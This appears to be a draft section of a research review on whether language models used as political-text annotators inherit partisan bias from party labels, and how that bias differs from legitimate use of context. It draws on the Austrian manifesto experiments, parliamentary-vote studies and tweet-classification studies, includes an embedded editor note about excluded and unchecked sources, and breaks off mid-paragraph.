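# Do language models used as annotators inherit human political bias, and how can inherited bias be told apart from use of context?

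## How annotators, human or machine, use what they already know

To measure where parties stand on immigration, political scientists split election manifestos into statements and have a reader mark each one as positive, negative, or neutral towards immigration. Some statements are ambiguous, such as this one from an Austrian manifesto: "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." "Modern" could mean easier entry for foreign workers or a points system that turns most applicants away, and "objective" could be a criticism of xenophobes or of sentimentalists. A reader will probably choose the friendlier meanings if told that the Greens wrote the sentence, and the harsher ones if told that the radical-right Freedom Party did. *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017) tested this in an experiment with human coders, which other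 researchers later repeated with language models.

In text annotation, or coding, a person or model (the annotator, or coder) assigns each text to a category under written instructions, called the codebook. A cue is information about who produced a text, such as a party label, a politician's name or a news outlet. In a blind condition, the annotator sees the same text without a cue. The cue effect is the change in the assigned category when only the cue changes. The annotator's prior is what the annotator expects of a source before reading the text.

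Researchers increasingly give this work to large language models, partly because of the price. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) found that several models could code 50,000 short posts for a few dollars, and that the best cheap models agreed with the reference labels on 97 to 99% of synthetic posts about academic research. Real political text is harder. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) took one coding task from each of 14 political science articles and gave 13 models and three doctoral students (the researchers themselves) the same codebook and 100 texts per task. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored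 between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers recruited online did worse than the models throughout.

The models disagreed with the students mostly on texts that also divided the students. On the easier tasks, the models' average agreement with one student was about 0.89 where the other two students agreed and 0.66 where they were split. When the team rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers should not automatically prefer a human label when a model disagrees with it. This casts doubt on the usual benchmark, the gold label, a careful human label that researchers treat as the correct answer. The students had no training and did not discuss hard cases, so a practised team would probably agree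 more.

None of this shows whether models rely on party names. If people and models rely on them in the same way, their agreement rises. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, also warn that annotation errors can distort a later statistical analysis even when accuracy looks high. Errors that vary with party are an obvious example, since party is often the variable under study.

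A model's expectations about parties start in pretraining, when it first learns to predict very large amounts of text. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) gives a simplified account of how this happens. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers that depends on the words that tend to occur with it. If newspapers and websites often mention a far-right party alongside discriminatory practices, the model comes to associate the party's name with those practices, and this association can affect how it labels a sentence containing the name. Post-training, the later training on instructions, examples and human preferences that turns the model into an assistant, can strengthen or weaken such associations.

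Instructions in the prompt do not fully override what a model already knows. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label toxic and hateful comments, first with only the name of the category and then with definitions, worked examples or automatically tuned prompts. The extra material corrected 34.8% of the initial errors. When the researchers supplied a definition from a different dataset, the labels shifted towards the wrong definition, but the models' stated confidence did not fall. These experiments concern a concept, toxicity, rather than a speaker, but they give some reason to doubt that an instruction such as "ignore the party" will be enough.

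### The odds from the wording and the odds from the record

Probability theory has a standard answer to how far a party name ought to move a label. Leave neutral statements aside, so that a text is either positive or negative towards immigration. Bayes' rule then gives

odds(positive, given wording and source) = [P(wording | positive) ÷ P(wording | negative)] × [P(positive | source) ÷ P(negative | source)]

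The first bracket gives the odds from the wording, which are how many times more likely these words are in a positive statement than in a negative one. A blind coder who thought positive and negative statements were equally common would give these same odds. The second bracket gives the odds from the source's record, which are how often the source has taken the positive side on this issue compared with the negative side.

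The multiplication is valid only if wording and source are independent given the stance, meaning that among statements with the same stance, the choice of words doesn't depend on the party. This condition fails if, for example, one party says "objective" mostly when it means strict, and another mostly when it means fair to applicants. The odds from the wording then differ between the two parties, so a good coder needs to know each party's vocabulary as well as its record.

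If the condition holds and the wording is perfectly balanced, the odds from the wording are 1 to 1. The source was positive in four out of five comparable statements, so the odds from its record are 4 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A blind coder would have said 50%, so the cue has moved the answer by 30 points. The record justifies all 30, and this is the warranted shift. A second annotator believes that the source is positive nine times out of ten, which gives odds of 9 to 1 and an answer of 90%. The cue effect is now 40 points, of which 30 are warranted and 10 are excess shift. In practice the researcher has to estimate the true odds from the record, and this is a large part of the difficulty.

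Annotators usually return a category, not a percentage, which can hide an exaggerated prior or magnify its effect. When the wording is even, an annotator with the accurate prior of 80% and one with a prior of 90% both write "positive". If the wording instead favors "negative" by 6 to 1, the odds of "positive" are 4 to 6 (40%) for the first annotator, who writes "negative", and 9 to 6 (60%) for the second, who still writes "positive". Even the accurate annotator distorts the totals. If every evenly worded statement from this party is labeled "positive", the count is 100% where the true share is 80%, and the party looks more uniform than it is.

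Prior knowledge changes the answer much less when the wording is clear. When the wording gives odds of 1 to 99, the blind answer is 1%, the accurate prior raises it to about 4% and the exaggerated one to about 8%, so all three annotators write "negative". Cue effects should therefore appear mostly in vague sentences, and Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that their coders relied on the party when a policy statement was ambiguous.

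### Four questions inside the word "bias"

A researcher who reports "bias" in an annotator may mean that the cue changed the label, that the task did not permit the annotator to use the cue, that the annotator's prior was wrong, or that the prior came from a tainted source. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

An experiment can test whether the cue changes the label. The researcher keeps the text fixed, changes or removes the name, and counts the labels that change. If the difference is larger than chance or repeated runs would produce, the cue has an effect, though that effect may be entirely warranted.

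Whether annotators should use the party cue depends on the scoring rule and on what the researcher wants to know. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) scored the same answers under a strict rule and a lenient one. Under the strict rule, "Democrats say the tax system should be implemented differently" states no position, because it names a change without a direction. Only "no stance" is correct, and any shift caused by the party's record is a mistake. Under the lenient rule, a coder may also infer a direction from context, as newspaper readers often do. A researcher studying how voters understand a manifesto needs coders who can see which party wrote it. But if the question is whether a party has changed its position, there is good reason to hide the name, since coders who rely on the party's past will tend to mark this year's statements to match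 it.

Checking whether the prior is accurate requires an outside record, such as votes or earlier manifestos. Agreement among annotators is a poor substitute because they may share the same exaggeration.

The origin of a model's prior does little to distinguish inherited bias from use of context, though it gets the most attention in discussions of language models. Apart from what a prompt or a search supplies, a model's information about the Freedom Party comes only from its training. Correct information that the party opposes immigration comes from human-made text, just as false information about the party would. So a prior can be inherited and still provide context. Vallejo Vera and Driggers claim that their models use relevant information to put a statement in context and also reflect the biases of the human text they learned from. A model uses context when an accurate prior helps it interpret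 a text in a task that calls for that prior. It shows inherited bias when an association learned from human-made training data moves its labels further than the facts support, or moves them in a task that does not call for that association.

### The annotator's own politics and gender

Human coders also have priors, which may differ from one coder to another. A conservative and a socialist may disagree about what the Greens usually want, or may interpret the same adjective differently. If so, the gold label depends partly on who coded the text.

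Van der Velden and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study of about 2,000 people in the Netherlands in 2022, then repeated it with about 2,000 Americans in 2023 without a separate preregistration. Each participant saw statements that either named a party or attributed the words to "X". The statements either took a clear position ("immigration should be made more difficult") or raised the subject without taking one ("many immigrants are crossing our borders"). Nearly everyone gave the expected answer on the clear statements. The distance between a participant's ideology and the party's had no overall effect on correct coding in either country. Some differences appeared on the vague statements, around ten percentage points in the Netherlands under the strict scoring and around five in the United States under the lenient scoring, but they were not consistently in the predicted direction.

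The team also argues that political knowledge matters when a sentence takes no explicit stance. That is plausible and fits the Bayesian picture, but the registered prediction about knowledge did not hold up overall. In an exploratory analysis of the vague statements, hiding the party's name cut the share of people who read a stance into them only from about 85% to 80%, so hiding the party does not remove readers' expectations.

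Other studies find larger effects of identity, and some find none. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (Webb Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that labels for both American images and Dutch texts differed significantly with the annotator's gender and political identity. For posts about a US election, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports an association between annotators' ideology and their use of two labels, with a strength of 0.27 for "speculation" and 0.17 for "hate speech" on a scale from 0 to 1. Conservatives tended to use "speculation" less and "hate speech" more. In *P1SCO* (2026), men and women chose different labels for social media comments, and men assigned more labels per comment.

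The effect of annotators' backgrounds seems to depend on the kind of label. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), a study of comments about COVID-19 vaccination, party affiliation affected how annotators classified the subject of a comment, but had no detectable effect on whether they thought the subject was vaccinated or whether they saw regret. Even for the affected label, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other about as well as annotators did in general, so a statistically clear difference can exist without changing most individual labels. For sexism in tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports no significant effect of gender and attributes 92% of the variation in labels to the tweets.

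Part of this disagreement may come from the statistics. Many earlier analyses did not account for each annotator labelling many texts, so one person's habits could look like a trait of that person's group. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) accounted for this, and for differences between texts, in four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, no annotator trait had a reliable effect on its own, but combinations of traits sometimes did. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In the other two datasets, the traits that mattered on their own were a moral concern for protecting others and the annotator's attitude to the particular comment. Together, the studies make it hard to defend any fixed correction for "liberal coders" or "female coders", but they give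 good reason to record who the coders were.

Bias in such labels matters for language models because researchers use the labels to score models and may also train models on them. Van der Velden and colleagues warn that a coding team that leans to one side politically can produce a skewed gold standard, and that an algorithm trained on skewed labels will reproduce the skew and often worsen it. A model that matches such a team sentence by sentence may be reproducing the team's exaggerations or using accurate information about the parties, and the agreement score is the same in both cases. To find out whether 4 to 1 or 9 to 1 is closer to the truth, a researcher needs evidence other than the labels, such as the party's votes in parliament.

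## The Austrian party-label experiment, with human coders and with language models

Political scientists worried about coders' expectations long before language models existed. Vallejo Vera and Driggers cite work going back to Laver and Garry's *Estimating Policy Positions from Political Texts* (2000) to support the point that party cues affect coding. Ordinary coding cannot show how large the effect is. If coders mark Green sentences as friendlier to immigrants than Freedom Party sentences, the Greens may simply have written friendlier sentences. Separating the effect of the label from the effect of the wording requires putting the wrong party's name on a sentence.

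### Ten coders and two hundred sentences

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer took 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian manifestos published between 1986 and 2013. They removed party names, references to neighbouring sentences and gender-sensitive language, presumably because inclusive word forms can reveal a left-wing author. They then randomly assigned each statement either no label or the label of one of four parties, the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) or the radical-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). Ten trained coders each read one version of all 200 statements and coded them as positive, negative or neutral/unclear, producing 2,000 codings, 400 of them for statements without a label.

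Coders called 47% of the unlabelled statements positive, 54% of those labelled Green and 41% of those labelled FPÖ. With about 400 codings per condition, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly seven points, so these raw shares are weak evidence on their own. A regression that controls for how positive each statement is to begin with provides stronger evidence.

The regression is an ordered logit. It assumes a hidden score that runs from negative to positive, with two cut points that divide it into the three labels, and each coefficient gives the distance that a party name pushes the score. In the version that Vallejo Vera and Driggers re-estimated from the original data, the Green label pushed the score up by 1.06 and the FPÖ label pushed it down by 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.20. The SPÖ label had a coefficient of 0.00 and the ÖVP label one of −0.09, so neither centrist party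 had a detectable effect. (The published abstract has the FPÖ result backwards, with coders "less likely" to choose the anti-immigration category. The negative coefficient leaves no doubt about the direction.)

Two of the ten coders used the three categories differently from the rest, which breaks an assumption of the model. When Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer relaxed the assumption for those two, the party effects hardly changed.

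The statements range from clear to vague. "Migrants are part of our society" is positive whoever wrote it, and a demand to immediately abolish the special rights of Turkish citizens is negative. "Immigration will be clearly regulated" could be read as positive or negative.

A model in the study's appendix complicates the suggestion that coders relied on the party when a statement was ambiguous. The model lets the party effect vary with the clarity of the statement, using the SPÖ as the baseline. None of the terms for that variation is statistically significant, and the effect of naming the Greens is if anything smaller for ambiguous statements than for clearly negative ones. Yet the same coefficients imply very different changes in the labels. For a typical ambiguous statement and the model's reference coder, replacing "Social Democrats" with "Greens" raises the chance of a positive label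 from about 16% to 31%. For a clearly negative statement the chance rises from almost zero to 1%, and for a clearly positive one it was already 99%. So coders need not have relied more on the party when a statement was ambiguous, since a similar effect was enough to change the label only where the wording left it open.

The list also keeps some of the original party names. The sentence about a "modern and objective immigration policy" came from the Greens, so a coder who gave it a friendly reading under the Green label was using true information. Other combinations must have looked odd, because random assignment could put the Green label on a statement declaring the FPÖ's sharpest opposition to "aggressive" immigrant Islam.

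Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer argue that context can make coding more valid if the coders' prior beliefs about the parties are correct, so they do not treat every shift as a mistake. The experiment did not measure whether those beliefs were correct.

### The same statements, given to four models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and to the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, from Meta. Unlike a person, a model can read the same statement afresh under another party's name if each prompt starts a new conversation, so every model labelled all 200 statements under all five conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. Some variation remains at that setting, so they ran each prompt ten times and took the majority label, reducing 40,000 answers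 to 4,000 labels.

Each model's labels were mostly consistent across the ten runs. Krippendorff's alpha was close to 1 for the Llama models and averaged 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least consistent of the four. Agreement between models was much lower, with alpha averaging about 0.61 across all four and 0.55 between the two from OpenAI. Switching models may therefore change many labels, even when repeated runs of either model produce stable ones.

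Llama 3.1's agreement with the human coders reached an alpha of 0.56, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Llama models' agreement was similar whichever party the label named. GPT-4o's was 0.68 on statements labelled SPÖ but only 0.37 on those labelled FPÖ. Its overall alpha of 0.55 hides that difference, which is a problem for anyone who wants to compare the two parties. The difference doesn't show whether GPT-4o overreacted to the FPÖ's name or the human coders made too little of it.

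Each of the four party names shifted the models' labels in the direction of that party's reputation. Compared with no label, the Green label raised the probability of "positive" by 13.9 percentage points and lowered "negative" by 10.9 and "neutral" by 3.0. The SPÖ label raised "positive" by 6.7 points. The FPÖ label raised "negative" by 17.2 points and lowered "positive" by 15.9. The ÖVP label had a small effect, about two points towards "negative" based on the regression coefficients, which was statistically significant only when the regression accounted for differences between statements.

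Vallejo Vera and Driggers emphasize the centrist parties, where the models showed bias and the human coders did not. For the SPÖ, this difference looks real. The SPÖ label's effect on the models was nearly half as strong as the Green label's. If the same ratio had held for the human coders, their SPÖ coefficient would have been about 0.5, just outside the margin of error around the 0.00 that the experiment found.

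The People's Party (ÖVP) label had about an eighth of the effect on the models that the FPÖ label had. An eighth of the human FPÖ effect is −0.10, close to the human estimate of −0.09 for the ÖVP. Human coders may therefore have reacted to the ÖVP label in the same proportion as the models did, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

### Are the models more sensitive than people?

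Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party cues influence models more than they influence human coders. In the regression that allows for differences between statements, the models' Green coefficient is 2.19, about twice the human figure. In the simplest regression, which does not allow for those differences, the models' coefficient is 0.56, about half the human figure of 1.06.

The labels are the same in both regressions. What changes is the unit of measurement. A logit has no natural unit for its hidden score, so it measures every push against the variation that the regression leaves unexplained:

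coefficient ∝ push from the party name ÷ spread of everything left unexplained

Statements differ greatly in how positive they are. A regression that ignores these differences includes them in the denominator of each party coefficient, which makes the coefficient smaller. When the regression accounts for them, the four party coefficients for the models grow by factors of 3.9 (Greens), 3.8 (SPÖ), 4.1 (ÖVP) and 3.8 (FPÖ). A change of unit would produce such even growth, so the larger coefficients give no reason to think that the parties matter more in one analysis than in the other.

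Comparing language models with people therefore requires the same kind of regression for both. For the simpler version, the human coefficients can be calculated from the raw shares. A rise from 47% to 54% corresponds to a logit coefficient of about 0.28, and a fall from 47% to 41% corresponds to about −0.24.

| Measure | People, Green label | Models, Green label | People, FPÖ label | Models, FPÖ label |
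|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share labelled positive, all statements (points) | +7 | +13.9 | −6 | −15.9 |
| Logit coefficient, ignoring differences between statements | about 0.28 | 0.56 | about −0.24 | −0.72 |
| Logit coefficient, allowing for those differences | 1.06 | 2.19 | −0.80 | −2.77 |
| Change in chance of "positive", typical statement (points) | +22 | +45.6 | −17 | about −13 |

In the first three rows, the models' response is about twice as large as the human one for the Greens and 2.5 to 3.5 times as large for the FPÖ. The last row needs more careful reading because Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's +22 and −17 points describe a statement in the middle of the range, where a party name has the most effect. The raw changes of +7 and −6 are much smaller because they average over all 200 statements, including the many that no party name could shift.

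The last row also contains the one comparison in which people look more sensitive, but only because the two groups have different baselines. According to the regression coefficients, the models rate a typical unlabelled statement neutral about 77% of the time and positive only 14%, so the FPÖ label can lower their positive share by at most 14 points. Human coders rate their typical unlabelled statement positive nearly half the time, so their share can fall much further. If we count negative ratings instead, the models look more sensitive, because the FPÖ label adds roughly 50 points for them and about five for people. Which group looks more sensitive can therefore depend on the category chosen when the comparison uses only one category and one typical statement.

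The coefficients in the third row also depend on how consistent the annotators are. Once the regression has accounted for the statements, much of the variation left in the denominator is inconsistency. Ten people disagree with one another and have lapses of attention, while a majority vote over ten runs at temperature zero removes most of a model's inconsistency. Two annotators who relied equally on party names would therefore get different coefficients if one was more consistent. The first row is less affected, because differences between statements account for most of the spread in both groups, so it is the best evidence that the models responded more to the party names. This evidence is stronger for the FPÖ than for the Greens, because the human figures have a margin of error of about seven points and the true human response to the Green label could be nearly as large as the models'.

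Some of the gap between the human coders and the models may also come from differences in procedure. Each person coded 200 statements with shuffled labels, some of them implausible. A coder who has just read an attack on immigrant Islam attributed to the Greens may start to discount the labels. The models received each statement in a new conversation, so earlier pairings could not affect their answers. A fairer test would show models the whole sequence, or show each person only a few statements.

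*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a different question: how far a political news article's sentiment towards a topic affects the ideology that annotators see in it. The study compared human and model labels. On partisan topics where all the annotators showed a significant effect, they agreed on its direction, but models without task-specific training systematically overstated its size. Training on human labels brought one such effect, in a single group of articles, closer to the human result. The study did not switch party labels, so it supports only the general idea that a model can get the direction of an association right and still give it too much weight.

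### What a random label can show

Randomly assigning party labels cannot establish where the shift in annotations comes from or whether it is an error, and Vallejo Vera and Driggers's claim of inherited bias depends on both.

An annotator can show a large cue effect without being prejudiced. Suppose an annotator has perfectly accurate beliefs about Austrian parties, and that among evenly worded statements, 80% of the Greens' are positive and 80% of the FPÖ's are negative. In ordinary work, the annotator follows the party name whenever the wording is even and is right 80% of the time on those statements, compared with 50% for a coder who can't see the party. If an experimenter then shuffles the party names without saying so, the annotator will keep rating evenly worded statements as positive when they carry the Greens' name and negative when they carry the FPÖ's. The annotator had reason to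 trust the names, but they no longer indicate who wrote each statement, so accuracy falls to 50%.

Random assignment establishes that the party name caused the change, because it rules out the explanation that Green sentences were friendlier to begin with. It does not establish whether relying on the name was warranted.

One way to interpret the logit coefficients is as changes in the odds a reader gives to a statement being positive. For a reader who thinks an unlabelled statement is as likely to be positive as not, the human results would correspond to a belief that about 74% of Green statements and 31% of FPÖ statements are positive. The models' coefficients would correspond to 90% and 6%. Those look like the beliefs of a more partisan observer. A count of real manifesto statements could show which pair of percentages is closer to the truth.

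The calculation fails, however, because category labels can magnify a mild belief. A perfectly consistent model that believed Green statements were positive just 60% of the time would still produce an enormous coefficient. The models in this experiment were nearly that consistent, so their large coefficients could reflect either exaggerated beliefs or moderate beliefs applied consistently.

Left-wing party names moved labels towards "positive" and right-wing ones towards "negative". This pattern fits two explanations equally well: prejudice absorbed from newspapers and websites, and accurate knowledge of Austrian politics. The models' resemblance to human coders also fits both.

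Vallejo Vera and Driggers concede most of this in their conclusion. They write that it is difficult to assess how far their proposed mechanism affects the labels because model training is opaque. They add that relying on context is not necessarily a problem, and that cues can improve the data as long as the models' priors are correct. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had set the same condition for human coders. Researchers cannot realistically identify a model's priors by reading its training data, and an update to the model may change them. The evidence supports this cautious conclusion better than it supports the abstract's statement about inherited bias.

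The Austrian material could support a stronger test than either team's main analysis. A real party wrote each statement, so a researcher could compare the labels annotators give under the true party name with those they give under false ones, and check both against the judgments of specialists who have read the surrounding manifesto. In one statement, for example, the FPÖ says it wants the integration of foreigners already living in Austria to succeed, which sounds friendly when no party is named. If the surrounding passage demands assimilation and an end to further immigration, an annotator who rates the statement as less friendly under the FPÖ label has understood it better than one who doesn't see the party name. If the passage is as friendly as the statement, that annotator has let the party's reputation bias the label.

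### Other countries and newer models

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. A newer model might have better information about the parties' records, which would make its expectations more accurate. It might also interpret ambiguous wording better and rely less on the party label. These changes would affect the size of the cue effect in different ways, so the Austrian figures are a poor guide to how a current model would behave.

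The nearest extension to other countries swaps party names on parliamentary motions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They kept only the clauses that propose an action, since the preambles often contain persuasive language. They told each model to vote for or against the motion, first with no party named and then with the motion attributed to every party in that parliament in turn. The bias index for a party is the average change in support when its name appears:

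index = 100% × average of (vote with the party named − vote with no party named)

A vote for a motion counts as 1 and a vote against it as 0. An index of −10% means that the motions lost a net ten votes in every hundred because of the party's name. Because gains and losses cancel, the index can be zero even when many votes changed.

Right-wing and far-right parties had the clearest negative scores in all three countries, particularly with Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Positive effects were smaller and less consistent. Llama 2 became more favourable when almost any Spanish party appeared, whatever its ideology. Mistral-7B became less favourable towards nearly all the Norwegian parties but showed little of this tendency in the other two countries. In these cases, the models seem to have reacted to the presence of a party name as much as to what the party stands for.

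These results show that names also matter in three more countries, though the models date from the same period as the Austrian study or earlier. They don't replicate that study, because voting is a different task. The Austrian coders had to decide what a sentence meant, and knowing its author's record can help with that. A model voting on a motion has to decide whether to support it, and the sponsor's identity has little bearing on the motion's merits once the proposed action is clear. The drop in support for right-wing sponsors is therefore harder to defend as use of context, unless the motion is so vague that its likely effects depend on who sponsors it.

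In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, a Spanish experiment from late 2026, models playing voters judged identical social media posts under the names of different party leaders. Outside the topic of corruption, a rival's name reduced support, while the name of the closest leader made little or no difference. Any name lowered support compared with the anonymous version. If something similar happens in annotation, part of the gap between a labelled and an unlabelled sentence comes from attributing the sentence to any political author. Comparing one party's label with another's removes that part. In the Austrian data, the difference between the Green and FPÖ labels is about 30 points for the models and 13 for the human coders, so the models still respond more to party labels on this measure.

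In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) gave models a related task, summarising and scoring 235 whole manifestos in 21 languages. The average scores correlated closely with surveys of country experts on most issues, including immigration. That alone doesn't show that the models relied on the text, since the experts answered from their general knowledge of the parties and a model that scored parties by reputation would match them too.

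Decentralisation is a better test because experts place parties all along the scale, while nearly all the manifestos favour it. The models' scores followed the manifestos rather than the experts' placements. If the models had merely recalled each party's reputation, their scores should have matched the experts' here too. So a party's reputation does not always override the text, at least when the text is long and fairly clear.

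The same project also found that models differed when a manifesto did not mention an issue. In its summaries, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the party's overall ideology, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro more often said only that the manifesto did not mention the issue. Benoit and colleagues leave researchers to choose between having more scores and having more certainty about each one. For a coder of single sentences, the corresponding choice is between "neutral or unclear" and a guess from the party's name.

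---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S5, the 2025 article by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, because the researcher's tool had marked it "not to be used" at any address, and the request for your confirmation is unanswered. The section relies on their 2024 preprint (S7) instead, so it lacks the flipped neutral labels, the persona prompts, the instruction to ignore the party, the temperature runs and the 200 less divisive statements. I can add them if you clear S5.

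The human study's 47/54/41% shares, the −17 points, the coders' training and the condition about correct priors come only from your brief and need checking against the full paper. Laver and Garry's remark is missing because the page had only citation details.

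## Labelling tasks that call for knowledge of the speaker

Some labelling tasks require annotators to use what they know about politics. In the autumn of 2020, a US senator's tweet praised "a friend, a neighbor, a mom" and added that she "could soon serve on the highest court in the land". The tweet doesn't mention a party, a policy or anyone's name. Its warm tone suggests a Republican senator only to a reader who knows that President Trump had nominated Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court, and that Republicans supported the nomination while Democrats opposed it. Without that knowledge, a reader would have to treat the two parties as equally likely.

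### Guessing a senator's party from one tweet

The tweet comes from an experiment in Törnberg (2023), *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, which used 250 tweets by Democrats and 250 by Republicans from the two months before the 2020 election. For each tweet, GPT-4, two political scientists and ten crowd workers from an online pool guessed the author's party. The instructions gave the dates and asked for an educated guess based on knowledge of US politics. Because a senator's party is a matter of public record, the guesses could be scored against a fact instead of other people's labels.

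The journal version, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024), used three experts with PhDs and added ten more countries. On the American tweets, GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time. The experts averaged 83.0% individually and reached 86.0% by majority vote. The crowd workers averaged 80.4% individually, and the ten workers' most common answer was right 85.4% of the time. The workers were carefully screened because a pilot without strict checks had produced answers no better than chance. GPT-4 was less accurate outside the United States. It still scored higher in every country than two conventional classifiers trained on thousands of labelled tweets, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

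GPT-4 and seven of the ten crowd workers classified the Supreme Court tweet correctly. BERT, the better of the two trained classifiers, got it wrong. On a tweet about Down Syndrome Awareness Month, two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed "Democrat", probably because they associate Democrats with support for minorities. GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican" and, when asked why, cited the party's opposition to abortion. Törnberg warns that such explanations may be rationalizations after the fact. The tweets had also been public for years, so GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them with the senator's name attached. A supplementary analysis of randomly selected users, whose party is not public, partly addresses this concern.

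GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its exact score is mainly of historical interest. The result still shows that a model can learn enough about two parties to identify their members more accurately than political scientists can.

The preprint also tested for partisan bias by counting how often each group answered "Democrat". The correct share was 50%, and every group exceeded it. GPT-4's excess was not significantly different from the experts', while the crowd workers' was significantly larger. In the Austrian experiment, nobody knew how much the party names should have changed the labels. Here the correct share is known, so the excess is an error within this sample, but it need not come from prejudice. Annotators were not told that the sample was evenly split, and some tweets, such as one mourning a friend, contain almost no clues to the writer's party. An annotator who believed that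 Democrats tweet more than Republicans would have guessed "Democrat" for those, and that belief might have improved accuracy outside this sample.

For the journal version, Törnberg relies mostly on another measure, macro F1, which scores the guesses for each party separately and averages the two scores. A tilt of this kind barely changes it. GPT-4 made 33 mistakes in 500 guesses. If all 33 had turned Republicans into Democrats, its macro F1 would still round to 0.934, the same as if the mistakes had been evenly divided. The small number of mistakes is more reassuring, because even in that worst case GPT-4 would have answered "Democrat" 283 times instead of 250, or 56.6% of the time.

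### Labelling a text and labelling its author

Another tweet in the sample quoted a verse from Psalm 100. GPT-4 and nine of the ten crowd workers correctly guessed "Republican". This is a sensible label for the author, because Republican politicians are more likely to quote scripture in public, but it would be a mistake to label the text that way, because the verse has no partisan content.

The difference matters when a researcher uses the labels. Suppose Republicans post nine out of ten such verses. An annotator who always answers "Republican" is right 90% of the time, which is the best anyone can do from the verse alone. But this labels every Democrat who quotes the Bible as a Republican, so a study of how Democrats appeal to religious voters would find no examples among these posts. The annotator used an accurate prior correctly, but the researcher asked about the author when the study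 needed a description of the text.

Törnberg's task is therefore strong evidence that outside knowledge is not bias in itself. It is less relevant to party cues, because the Austrian coders knew the party and had to work out the stance, whereas GPT-4 was given the words and had to work out the party. GPT-4's accuracy suggests that it had learned what American politicians from each party tend to write. An accurate prior requires that knowledge, but the task did not test how much weight GPT-4 would have given to a party label printed beside the tweet.

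### Party positions from whole manifestos

Labelling manifestos is closer to ordinary annotation, because the researcher already knows the author and wants to know what the document says. Benoit and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each read the full manifesto in its original language and write a short English summary of its position on each of six issues. Each model then scored all three summaries of an issue from 1 to 7, or answered "not applicable" if the summary gave no clear position. The models did this once with worked examples and once without, and the team averaged the 18 scores for each issue. The results were much worse when the team skipped the summaries and had the models score the manifestos directly.

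The correlation with expert surveys was 0.87 to 0.92 on four issues, 0.82 on the environment and 0.49 on decentralisation. To estimate the highest correlation that could be expected, the team repeatedly split a panel of experts in half. The two halves correlated at 0.88 to 0.95 on the same four issues, 0.84 on the environment and 0.78 on decentralisation. Except on decentralisation, the models agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other. Three newer models with downloadable weights did nearly as well.

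Benoit and colleagues suggest that the gap on decentralisation arises because parties play down unpopular positions in their manifestos and experts correct for this. A model that made the same correction would describe the party more accurately than the manifesto. The models' scores followed the manifestos, which is evidence against simple recall.

The team also tested directly whether GPT-4o was recalling party positions from memory. They removed party names from the summaries, had GPT-4o score them again, and found a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores. They describe this as compelling evidence against recall, but the test is weaker than that. Only 1,412 of the summaries (49%) contained a name to remove. The correlation covers 2,298 pairs of scores, so in at least 886 of them GPT-4o scored the same text twice. The team also removed the names only after the summaries were written.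 Whichever model wrote them was given the whole manifesto with the party's name in it, and anything that model added from memory would have stayed in the summary.

A correlation also cannot detect the error that matters most here. Suppose three parties score 3, 4 and 5 when their names are hidden, and 2, 4 and 6 when their names are visible. The names have doubled the distance between the parties, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. An exaggerated prior would have this effect by pushing left-wing parties further left and right-wing parties further right. The average change in each party's score would reveal this error. Hiding the names before the summary stage would make the test stronger, although a model might recognise a well-known party from its slogans and proposals.

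### When a channel name changes the label

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra, 2025) measured how explicitly giving models the source affects their accuracy. GPT-4o and two smaller models labelled YouTube videos and news articles as liberal, neutral or conservative. The articles came from Ad Fontes and AllSides, two collections whose labels are based on human ratings. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy. Random guessing would score about 33% on the YouTube and Ad Fontes sets, which are evenly balanced across the three labels.

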